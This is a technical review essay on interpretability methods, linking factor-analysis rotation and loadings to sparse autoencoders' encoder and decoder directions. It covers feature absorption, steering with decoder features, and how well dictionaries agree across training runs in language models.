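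*Independent component analysis* uses the same idea more generally. It assumes that the data are mixtures of independent sources and tries to recover them. A common version first transforms the data so that all directions have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix is then the same under every rotation, so the method looks for the rotation that makes the scores least Gaussian, using either high or low kurtosis. At most one source can be Gaussian, because any rotation of two Gaussian sources would fit the data equally well. The order and signs of the sources remain arbitrary. According to Rohe and Zeng, researchers in this field rediscovered Maxwell's theorem and some of the main methods of factor analysis.

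Rohe and Zeng's own result is about the older method of combining principal components with varimax. They assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, that the factors are independent, and that each factor has a kurtosis above 3. Under these assumptions, and with some limits on extreme values, the rotated components converge to the true factor values as the data grow, although their order and signs may differ. As an example, they analysed which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the leading components showed streaks at various angles, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

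Independence is a strong assumption to make about concepts in text. Rotated principal components are always uncorrelated, so the method can't recover two concepts that correlate, such as praise and politeness, even with unlimited data.

Varimax also needs enough data. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, studied the easiest case, in which the analyst observes the factor values exactly except for an unknown rotation. For k factors with a fixed kurtosis above 3, varimax needs on the order of k² observations, and with fewer it almost certainly fails when k is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 100 observations for ten factors and about 17 million for 4,096. Their guarantee requires more data as the kurtosis approaches 3, though they don't know whether all of it is necessary.

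Sparse loadings can fix the axes even if the factors are Gaussian. In *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024), every measurement depends on at most one factor, as in the verbal and spatial columns of the table. The paper proves that the data then determine the factors up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. The method enforces this condition by requiring the columns of loadings to be nonnegative and at right angles, since two nonnegative columns have a dot product of zero only if no measurement loads on both. The researchers applied the method to air pressure around the globe, where each factor covers a region, but they concede that the assumption may not suit images. The assumption is also a poor fit for activation coordinates if each coordinate responds to many features.

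### Stable axes and meaningful axes

Early evidence from language processing shows that an axis can be stable without being the right one for a concept. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) trained two sets of 100-dimensional word vectors on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. This kind of training barely constrains the axes, so two sets can differ by a rotation even when the cosines between their words are nearly the same.

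Zobnin rotated both sets of word vectors to their principal axes, which run in the directions of greatest variation, and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis. The leading axes of the two sets shared many more of these words than the original axes had. Later axes matched less well because their variances were nearly equal, which leaves principal axes poorly determined. In several published sets of Russian word vectors, some leading axes had recognisable themes, such as surnames, foreign words or fairy-tale characters.

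But variance alone can't separate concepts that vary equally, like the verbal and spatial factors in the example. Zobnin also scored each axis by whether similar words had similar values on it, and proved that no rotation can change the average score over all axes. The average stays fixed because the score uses only squares and pairwise products of an axis's entries, whereas varimax uses fourth powers. Rotating to the principal axes only concentrates the high scores in the leading ones.

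In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested directly for structure that a rotation would disturb. The CLIP model represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. The researchers took the principal component scores of a set of images, scaled to equal variance, and left out the leading component because it mostly reflected the average. For comparison, they applied a different random rotation to each image's scores, which keeps every image's distance from the origin but removes any preferred directions.

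They compared the real and rotated data on two measures, the average departure of the components' kurtosis from 3 and the highest varimax value any rotation could reach. For ImageNet photographs, both measures were far above the range for the rotated data. For images of pure noise, neither measure was unusual, with p-values of 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for varimax. When random numbers replaced the CLIP vectors, the p-values were 0.55 and 0.60.

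This is good evidence that photographs have preferred directions in CLIP's space. It doesn't show that varimax finds them, because the data can depart from perfect symmetry in many ways. For example, two equally large clusters would break the symmetry, but the data would have low kurtosis along the line through their centres, and varimax favours directions with high kurtosis.

Zhao and colleagues then used varimax to divide CLIP's 512-dimensional image vectors into 50 concepts. In one randomly chosen example, the images with the highest scores all showed screws or similar objects, whereas an unrotated component mixed screws with knitwear. They also removed background concepts from the image vectors of a dataset in which water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. CLIP's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 38.1 to 60.7 percent. Rebuilding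 the vectors from all 50 concepts gave only 39.0 percent.

The improvement is large, but it is evidence about a group of concepts, not each axis. Since the concept directions are at right angles, setting several scores to zero removes the whole space they span. Any rotation within that space would have given the same accuracy. Varimax may still have helped by separating the background space from the bird space, though the comparison didn't include removing unrotated components.

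### Mixtures of factor analysers

The regional factor models that Shafran and colleagues fitted to language-model activations form a *mixture of factor analysers*. In region k, the model is

h = μₖ + Fₖc + e

where μₖ is the region's centre and Fₖ contains its loadings. The team found starting centres by grouping nearby activations, and started with random loadings. They then adjusted the centres, loadings and unique variances together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, the model computes the probability that it belongs to each region, based on the region's overall frequency and how well its factor model fits that activation.

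The factors are assumed to be Gaussian, so rotating them does not change the model's fit. With ten factors per region, an analyst could choose 45 angles freely in each region. But no rotation of the factors moves the region's centre. Shafran and colleagues steered by moving an activation part of the way towards a centre. In most settings, this worked better than steering with sparse autoencoder features, and it typically scored about twice as high for coherence and for expressing the intended concept. That result supports using the regions as units of analysis but provides little evidence about the axes inside them.

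The axes were nevertheless easy to interpret. For a sample of regions, the team used a language model to judge whether the 12 highest-scoring texts on an axis shared a pattern of meaning or form, and separately whether the 12 lowest-scoring texts did. They had checked the model's labels against those of graduate students, and both rarely chose "no pattern". In a region about films, for instance, the axes separated genres. But rotated axes would have fitted just as well, so an axis can have a sensible name, as "general ability" does, without being one that the data single out.

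However, the Gaussian distribution is an assumption of the model, and the activations in a region may not follow it. If their scores have streaks, rotating the ten factors with varimax could pick out definite axes.

### Do language models share coordinate axes?

The axes discussed so far are directions that an analyst chooses for the factors. A network also has built-in axes, the coordinates of h. In the feed-forward blocks of a language model, these axes are privileged by design because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. It applies no such function to the *residual stream*, the running activation vector that each block reads and adds to. Changing the weights of the surrounding blocks can largely compensate for a rotation of this vector, so many researchers treat its coordinates as arbitrary.

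De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this assumption on 12 language models from six families, with up to 3 billion parameters. They reasoned that if the coordinates are arbitrary, randomly rotated coordinates should match other systems as well as the original coordinates do.

To compare two models, they fed both the same 627 sentences. They used some of the sentences to match each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the coordinates. They used the same method to compare the models with brain scans of people reading the sentences, and with linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

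| What the coordinates had to match | Advantage of original coordinates (correlation) | Models or pairs with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
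| Correct categories, such as insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The original coordinates have a consistent but small advantage. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. A correlation of 0.27 means that a matched coordinate accounts for only around 7 percent of the variance in its partner. Two copies of one model trained from different random starting points matched better, at 0.30, but their correlation fell by about as much after rotation.

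De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It did better on held-out data than the original coordinates for every target and every model, and the gap was large for the models and linguistic features. A single rotation for all 16 feature tasks worked about as well as a separate one for each. The original coordinates are therefore not arbitrary, but they aren't the best available axes either, and de Varda and colleagues call them "partially canonical".

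In every model, the weights of linear probes for these features were also concentrated on fewer coordinates than after a random rotation. A researcher who studies single coordinates can therefore learn something they wouldn't learn from a random direction, but will miss most of what other directions contain.

Most of the preference comes from training. Across five sizes of the Pythia model, the average advantage rose from 0.003 before training, which is too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's update separately and so, unlike plain gradient descent, doesn't treat all rotations of the coordinates alike. A preference for particular axes in the feed-forward neurons may also carry over to the residual stream. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

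### From a subspace to a single direction

Rotating the axes inside a subspace does not affect the truth of claims about the whole subspace, such as the claim that ten directions together account for half the variance in a region, or that removing all ten stops a model from recognising backgrounds. To claim that one of the ten has a special role, a researcher needs evidence that would change under rotation.

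Researchers often compare a concept vector with random directions in the whole activation space. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction has on average only 0.24 percent of its squared length inside a given ten-dimensional subspace. If the concept vector outperforms such directions, that may show only that the subspace matters. A fairer test compares the vector with other directions inside the same subspace.

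Finding a concept's direction from labelled texts doesn't show that the direction is privileged in the network. Suppose a network represents emotions in a plane. One researcher labels texts by how pleasant and how excited they are, and another by how enthusiastic and how anxious. Each could find accurate vectors for both concepts, even though one pair of axes is rotated relative to the other. These vectors would show where enthusiasm lies in the plane. Claiming that the network organises emotions around enthusiasm would take further evidence, such as scores that form streaks along that axis, or the same axis, rather than a rotation of it, recurring across separately trained networks.

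A strong steering effect doesn't show that a direction is privileged either. For any one input and output, the projection of the gradient r onto the subspace has the largest effect per unit length of any direction in the subspace, even if the network has no preferred axes. The evidence is stronger if the same direction works best across many inputs and several different indicators of the concept in the output, while nearby directions in the subspace do clearly worse.

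## Which half of a sparse autoencoder holds the concept vector?

A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep most feature strengths at zero, so its axes are less arbitrary than those of a Gaussian factor model. But it learns two vectors for each feature, the encoder weights and the decoder direction, and a researcher still has to decide which one stands for the concept. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) note that earlier work usually takes the decoder direction alone, but they treat a feature as the pair because the encoder weights read from the activation and the decoder direction writes to it.

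### The equations

For feature i, let wᵢ be the encoder weights, bᵢ a constant and aᵢ the decoder direction. The encoder computes the feature's strength,

zᵢ = σ(wᵢ'h + bᵢ)

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from all the strengths,

ĥ = a₀ + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ

where a₀ is a constant vector. The activation function σ sets most strengths to zero. ReLU does this to negative values, JumpReLU to all values below a learned threshold, and TopK to all but the k largest. Training minimizes the average of

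|h − ĥ|² + λ × penalty

where the penalty is the sum of the strengths or the number that aren't zero. TopK needs no penalty because k already limits the number.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) explain in *Aligned Training* that a penalty on the sum of the strengths can be lowered without changing ĥ. For example, halving wᵢ and bᵢ and doubling aᵢ halves the strength but leaves ĥ the same. Researchers therefore keep every decoder direction at length 1, or multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Factor analysts deal with the same freedom to rescale by giving every factor a variance of 1.

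The decoder direction aᵢ is a loading vector because it gives the change in each coordinate of ĥ when the strength rises by one unit. The encoder weights wᵢ are score weights. *Steering LLMs?* matches them the same way, describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without labels, and cites Haufe and colleagues as a reason not to expect clean concept vectors in the encoder.

The match isn't exact. A factor score is a weighted sum of the measurements, whereas σ makes a feature's strength a nonlinear function of its inputs. Factors can take negative values, but feature strengths usually can't, so a feature for praise can't also represent criticism by changing sign. A factor analyst estimates a unique variance for each measurement and gives noisy measurements less weight, while a sparse autoencoder has no model of the noise and its reconstruction error counts all coordinates equally.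 Thurstone's score weights can be calculated from the loadings and Σ, whereas training has to find the encoder weights separately.

### Two overlapping features

Suppose feature 1 has the decoder direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has (0.6, 0.8). If their true strengths are c₁ and c₂, the activation is

h = (c₁ + 0.6c₂, 0.8c₂)

Reading feature 1 with its own decoder direction gives c₁ + 0.6c₂, so an input with one unit of feature 2 and none of feature 1 scores 0.6 on feature 1. The encoder weights (1, −0.75) remove this interference, because c₁ + 0.6c₂ − 0.75 × 0.8c₂ = c₁. For feature 2, the weights (0, 1.25) give c₂.

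Each of these encoder vectors has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with the other. Each has length 1.25, so its cosine with its own decoder direction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A cosine below 1 does not imply bad training. These vectors are the Bartlett weights for coordinates with equal noise, and the weight of −0.75 makes the second coordinate a suppressor.

The decoder direction is the right choice for steering here. Adding (1, 0) to h raises feature 1 by one unit and leaves feature 2 unchanged. Adding the encoder weights for feature 1, scaled to raise that feature by one unit, also lowers feature 2 by 0.6.

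A dictionary with more features than coordinates can't remove all interference this way. If the other decoder directions span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them. The activation function has to remove the remaining interference.

### Why the decoder contains pattern coefficients

Suppose the strengths are fixed, and measure everything from its average. Choosing decoder directions to minimize the squared reconstruction error is then an ordinary regression of each activation coordinate on all the strengths. With the directions as the columns of F, the solution is

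F = CP⁻¹

where C contains the covariances of the coordinates with the strengths, and P is the covariance matrix of the strengths. If the strengths have variance 1, C contains structure coefficients and F contains pattern coefficients.

In the two-feature example, let both strengths have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The covariances of h with feature 1 are (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4), and those with feature 2 are (1.1, 0.8). The regression gives

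[(1.3, 0.4) − 0.5 × (1.1, 0.8)]/0.75 = (1, 0)

which is the true direction. A mean difference between inputs with more and less of feature 1 would point along (1.3, 0.4) instead. A decoder thus holds other features fixed without needing labels for them, although only features in the dictionary count.

If the strengths were plain weighted sums W'h, the same regression would give ΣW(W'ΣW)⁻¹, the conversion formula of Haufe and colleagues. As with that formula, if the encoder computes the wrong strengths, the decoder will have the wrong directions. In practice the result is only approximate, because training changes both halves together and often constrains the lengths of the decoder's vectors.

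### Tied weights

Some early sparse autoencoders tied their weights, using the same vector for each feature in the encoder and the decoder, which is like using loadings as score weights. Tied weights recover the features exactly if the decoder directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1. If the directions overlap, the threshold has to remove the interference between features.

In the example, suppose every strength is 0 or 1 and the threshold is 0.7. When only one feature is present, tied weights give the right strengths, because the interference of 0.6 is below the threshold. When both are present, each scores 1.6, and the rebuilt activation is 60 percent too long. Tying the weights therefore assumes that features with similar directions rarely occur together.

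Brzozowski and Chung found that tying reduced the number of *dead* features, which never become active, but made reconstruction worse. They propose a weaker constraint, wᵢ'aᵢ = 1. Every encoder vector that satisfies it has the form

wᵢ = aᵢ/|aᵢ|² + a vector at right angles to aᵢ

For feature 1, this is (1, 0) + (0, −0.75). The constraint fixes the first part, so that one unit of the feature counts as one unit. Training sets the second part, which removes interference. Bartlett weights always satisfy the same constraint, but regression weights don't. In the three-test example, the dot product of the regression weights with the loadings is 0.77 rather than 1.

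In ordinary sparse autoencoders for Pythia, LLaMA and Gemma models, Brzozowski and Chung found two clusters of features, one with wᵢ'aᵢ near 1 and the other near 0. A value near 0 is a much worse sign than a cosine of 0.8, because adding the feature's decoder direction to an activation then barely changes the feature's own reading. The dot product also correlated at 0.32 with how well a language model could explain the feature. With the constraint, the share of dead features fell from about 20 percent to almost none in dictionaries of about 4,000 features, and reconstruction improved. These training experiments covered only Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

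Liu and Deng report that encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned, as measured by cosine similarity, in sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the mismatch, where there is one, as natural and benign. It reports that activations cluster around a large average vector and that encoder weights are almost perpendicular to it. This makes sense for a detector, since a weight along the average vector would add nearly the same amount to every input's score. The paper treats the decoder direction as the concept and reports that features with more similar decoder directions had more similar explanations (a rank correlation of 0.42). This result moderately supports using decoder directions to compare what features mean.

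### What a one-step encoder misses

An encoder computes all the strengths in one step. *Sparse coding* instead searches for the best sparse set of strengths for each activation, improving its estimate over many steps. The loss of accuracy from using the encoder is called the *amortisation gap*. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find an optimal sparse solution for every activation.

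*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder can't recover feature strengths in general. The theorem applies when there are more features than coordinates, two or more features can be active together, and sparse coding could recover the strengths.

The earlier dictionary of three directions that add up to zero shows why. Subtracting the smallest linear score recovered its strengths exactly as long as at least one feature was off. Now suppose a ReLU encoder with weights w and constant b could always recover feature 1:

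- With feature 1 alone at strengths 1 and 2, w'a₁ + b = 1 and 2w'a₁ + b = 2, so w'a₁ = 1 and b = 0.
- With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, w'a₁ + w'a₂ = 1, so w'a₂ = 0.
- With features 1 and 3 both at strength 1, w'a₃ = 0 for the same reason.

But a₁ = −a₂ − a₃, so w'a₁ would have to be 0 as well as 1. No such encoder exists.

In simulations with 16 features, eight coordinates and three active features, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding recovered the features' strengths more than 10 percent better than a sparse autoencoder. They then compared encoders on GPT-2 activations. One language model explained each feature, and another used the explanation to predict when the feature would be active. An encoder with an extra hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, while the standard encoder and sparse coding both scored about 0.6. The team suspects it hadn't trained sparse coding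 well. An older worry is that a more powerful encoder could find features that the network itself doesn't use, and a better explanation score doesn't rule this out.

A better encoder may not help much if the decoder directions are wrong. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026, *Stop Probing, Start Coding*) created data from known directions and tested methods on combinations of features that were missing from the training data. Given the true directions, sparse inference allowed about 97 percent accuracy in predicting whether a chosen feature was above 0.5, even with 10,000 features. But when they kept a sparse autoencoder's learned directions and replaced only its encoder with sparse inference, recovery hardly improved.

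They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. This fits the factor model, in which the best score weights depend on the loadings, so wrong loadings give wrong scores. The encoder may still be partly at fault, though, because a sparse autoencoder learns its decoder from the strengths that the encoder supplies during training.

The differences were small on real activations. Across eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers averaged 95.8 percent accuracy using strengths from classical dictionary learning and 94.6 percent using those from a TopK sparse autoencoder. A probe on the raw activations reached 95.6 percent.

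### Feature absorption

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well and still divide it among features in the wrong way. In *feature absorption*, a general feature stops responding to inputs that activate a more specific feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits the finding to Chanin and colleagues (2024) and says absorption leaves systematic gaps in the general feature.

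Suppose a network represents "starts with S" by (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the word "snake". Then "snake" has the activation (1, 1), and other words that start with S have (1, 0). A sparse autoencoder could learn either of these dictionaries, and both reconstruct the activations perfectly.

| | Intended features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, "starts with S" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder, "snake" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
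| Encoder, "starts with S" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Encoder, "snake" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Active features for "snake" | 2 | 1 |

The penalty favours absorption because absorption needs only one active feature for "snake". Even if each strength is multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, the penalty is 1.41 with absorption, compared with 2 without it.

Absorption damages the general feature's encoder, which misses "snake", and the specific feature's decoder direction, which now includes "starts with S". The other half of each feature is still right, so a researcher could still steer with the general feature's decoder direction. So neither the encoder nor the decoder is always the safer half.

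*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures absorption using the first letters of words. For each letter, it uses probes on the feature strengths to find the main features, and compares them with a direction in the activations that represents the letter. It counts full absorption when all the main features are off for a word and another feature accounts for at least 40 percent of the activation's projection onto that direction. A second measure covers partial absorption, where the main features are active but too weak.

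Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different failure, in which specific features such as apple, banana and pear disappear into a general one for fruit. If k specific features are active and each differs from the general one by α, representing them separately costs kλ in penalties. The general feature alone costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of kα². It is therefore cheaper when

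λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three active features and α = 0.5, this happens above λ = 0.375. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the switch came within 15 percent of the predicted value in all 30 settings. Both failures occur because the penalty rewards using fewer features, whether or not the network does.

### Steering with decoder directions

Researchers usually steer with a dictionary by adding decoder directions to the activation. They can choose a single feature, or compare two sets of texts and combine the features whose strengths differ most. If they kept every feature, weighted by the difference in its average strength, the sum would equal the ordinary mean difference, apart from reconstruction error. Any advantage over the mean difference must therefore come from leaving out some features or reweighting the rest.

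In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared such combinations with mean differences and probe weights. They also tried replacing some of the chosen features with others that had similar decoder directions but less striking differences in strength. The table shows the percentage of successful outputs on three tasks. "Conflicts" are cases where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

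| Task and model | Mean difference | Probe | Selected features | With similar features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Detoxification, Llama-2-7B | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Conflicts, Llama-2-7B | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Detoxification, Gemma-2-2B | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Conflicts, Gemma-2-2B | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 | 59.7 |

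Selected features beat the mean difference in five of the six cases, but the comparison doesn't hold side effects equal. For sentiment in Llama-2-7B, the fluency score was 4.37 with the mean difference and 3.98 with selected features. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compare methods more fairly, at strengths that change the model's output distribution equally.

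Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, instead changed the training by adding a penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders for a small model, Pythia-70M. Since they also kept every decoder direction at length 1, the penalty affected only the encoder. Many features ended up with closely aligned encoder and decoder vectors, much as a penalty moves a probe towards the mean difference. The fraction of live features shared across training runs also rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

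Steering success, as judged by another language model, rose from 57 of 900 attempts (6.3 percent) to 72 of 555 (13.0 percent). But the penalty left only 1,699 live features out of 16,384. The 13.0 percent also excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid explanation. If steering with those had always failed, the success rate would have been 8.0 percent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't test its effect separately.

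### Choosing features by what they write

The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and people usually name the feature after those texts, but steering uses the decoder. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) therefore gives each feature two scores. Both use the words that the decoder direction promotes when the model's output weights are applied to it. The input score measures how well these words match the texts that activate the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the effect of steering with it. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

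Liu and Deng found that the encoder and decoder can suggest different kinds of feature. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder vectors picked out a coherent group of input words, while almost no decoder directions promoted a coherent group of output words. By the last layer, more than half of the decoder directions promoted one. Removing features that promoted such a group changed the leading word's score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of the same size. Removing a feature subtracts zᵢaᵢ from the activation, so this tests the decoder direction but not the reading of the encoder.

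A decoder direction can also matter without promoting any particular word, because other parts of the network use it. Kaneko and colleagues estimate these connections by multiplying the decoder directions at one layer by the encoder weights at the next. Each product wⱼ'aᵢ estimates how strongly feature i could activate feature j. The calculation leaves out thresholds and competition between features, so it indicates a possible connection rather than a measured effect.

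The best evidence that individual decoder directions can steer well comes from *Steering LLMs?*, which revisits the poor result for sparse autoencoders on AxBench. It labels features with the tags people gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature gets a tag if the posts in which it is often active are mostly the posts with that tag. The method also requires a minimum output score, keeps the 50 best matches and chooses a separate steering strength for each feature.

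On Gemma-2-9B, features for several Stack Exchange topics steered the model about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but as a group they steered it less well than prompting did. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, for example, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking.

The choice of features can't explain all of the improvement, because the simpler labels also made prompting work better. The method keeps only the best matches, so its results show what some decoder directions can do rather than what a typical one does. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference, so features chosen carefully by when they are active can also have the intended effect. The same method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

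## Do sparse dictionaries find the same features twice?

A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights, and check whether the two dictionaries contain the same features. Agreement wouldn't show that the network uses those features, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls it a "pre-requisite" for finding the true features. If the two runs give different lists, at most one can be the list of features the network uses.

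Both lists can still be partly right. Suppose a network uses 100,000 features and each dictionary holds a random 16,384 of them. Two runs would then share only about 16 percent of their features, even if every feature in both were correct. Disagreement between runs is therefore evidence against treating either dictionary as complete, but it doesn't show that every feature in them is wrong.

Agreement doesn't show that the features are right either. In the earlier example of absorption, the penalty favours a "starts with S" feature that misses the word "snake", so every run could learn the same faulty pair of features.

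### Matching factors and matching features

Psychologists had to compare factors from different samples of people long before anyone compared dictionaries. They usually do it with the *congruence coefficient*, which Cyril Burt introduced in 1948 and Ledyard Tucker made popular. For the loadings x and y of the same tests in two samples, it is

Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² Σyᵢ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two loading vectors. Unlike a correlation, it doesn't subtract the averages first, so two factors can look alike just because all their loadings are positive. The loadings (0.8, 0.7, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) rank the tests in opposite orders and have a correlation of −1, but their congruence is 0.97.

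Factor analysts' judgments suggest that a congruence of 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity and that factors above 0.95 count as equal. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes the cut-offs between 0.80 and 0.95 as mostly rules of thumb. In *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, Korth and Tucker (1975) simulated how high congruence gets between matched but unrelated factors. But a significance test has limited use, because values below 0.80 can be significant even for factors known to differ.

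Features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so a researcher has to pair them before comparing two dictionaries. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose feature A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two features in the other dictionary, and feature B has 0.85 and 0.1 with the same two. Giving A its best match would leave B with 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead gives A its second-best match and B its best, for a total of 1.65.

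Interpretability researchers often count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. This threshold corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, and psychometricians would consider it too low. But high cosines are much less likely to occur by chance in a high-dimensional space. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with it. So a cosine of 0.7 is good evidence that two features are related, but weak evidence that they are the same.

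### When sparsity makes a dictionary unique

Sparsity can determine the feature strengths once the directions are known. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a stronger result, in which the directions are unknown too. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most k out of m directions, each multiplied by some strength, and that two conditions hold:

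- No two different combinations of k or fewer directions give the same activation.
- The data contain enough varied examples of every possible set of k directions.

Any other dictionary of m directions that reconstructs all the activations exactly, using at most k directions for each, must then contain the same directions, though their order and scale can differ.

The proof starts from the fact that activations built from the same k directions fill a k-dimensional subspace. If there are enough of these activations, the second dictionary must build at least k of them from one set of k of its own directions, so that set spans the same subspace. The overlaps between subspaces then determine the individual directions. With k = 2, for example, the plane of directions 1 and 2 meets the plane of directions 1 and 3 in the line along direction 1.

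With ten features that occur two at a time, there are 45 possible pairs, and 135 random examples are enough, three for each pair. With 16,384 features that occur 64 at a time, the number of possible sets has 181 digits, so no training run could cover them.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relax these conditions. The data need to cover only some of the sets, as long as each feature is the only one common to all the sets it belongs to. If the reconstruction error is small enough, the error in the directions is at most proportional to it. Even a dictionary that is too large must contain some of the right directions. For example, if there are 100 true features and each occurs in two of the sets, a dictionary of 110 must include at least 90 of them, up to the same small error. But the proof still requires an astronomical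 number of examples for each set. Fewer may be enough in practice, so the theorems neither guarantee nor rule out a unique dictionary at realistic sizes.

Real activations may also break the other conditions. If two features always occur together, the data determine only the plane they span. If three features lie in one plane and two of them can be active together, a combination of those two can equal a multiple of the third. The reconstruction is never exact, and nobody knows the true number of features.

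Training can also stop at a poor solution. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the data grow. The proof assumes, among other things, that the best solution is unique and that training gets close to it, and more data alone doesn't guarantee either condition.

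### Features that appear in only one run

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. They matched features between the runs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

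The two runs shared 42 percent of their features. The figure was 30 percent for an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. On average, about 35 percent of the features in one run had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1 percent would have been missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur in most runs while others hardly ever do.

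The unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but some were clearly interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine of about 0.10. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could easily miss an interpretable feature like this.

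Larger dictionaries overlapped less, as did dictionaries with more features active at a time. Longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries from ReLU autoencoders, which penalize the sum of the feature strengths, overlapped more than those from TopK autoencoders.

Ghosh and colleagues studied the effect of training data more closely by comparing autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the results for a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B.

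| Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Also a cosine above 0.7 in both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million tokens, when almost none of the features had settled. So good reconstruction doesn't mean that another run would find the same features.

Two features can also be partners in both matchings and still respond to different things. In one such pair, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both features have the same position number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different starting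 weights would probably agree less than the table suggests.

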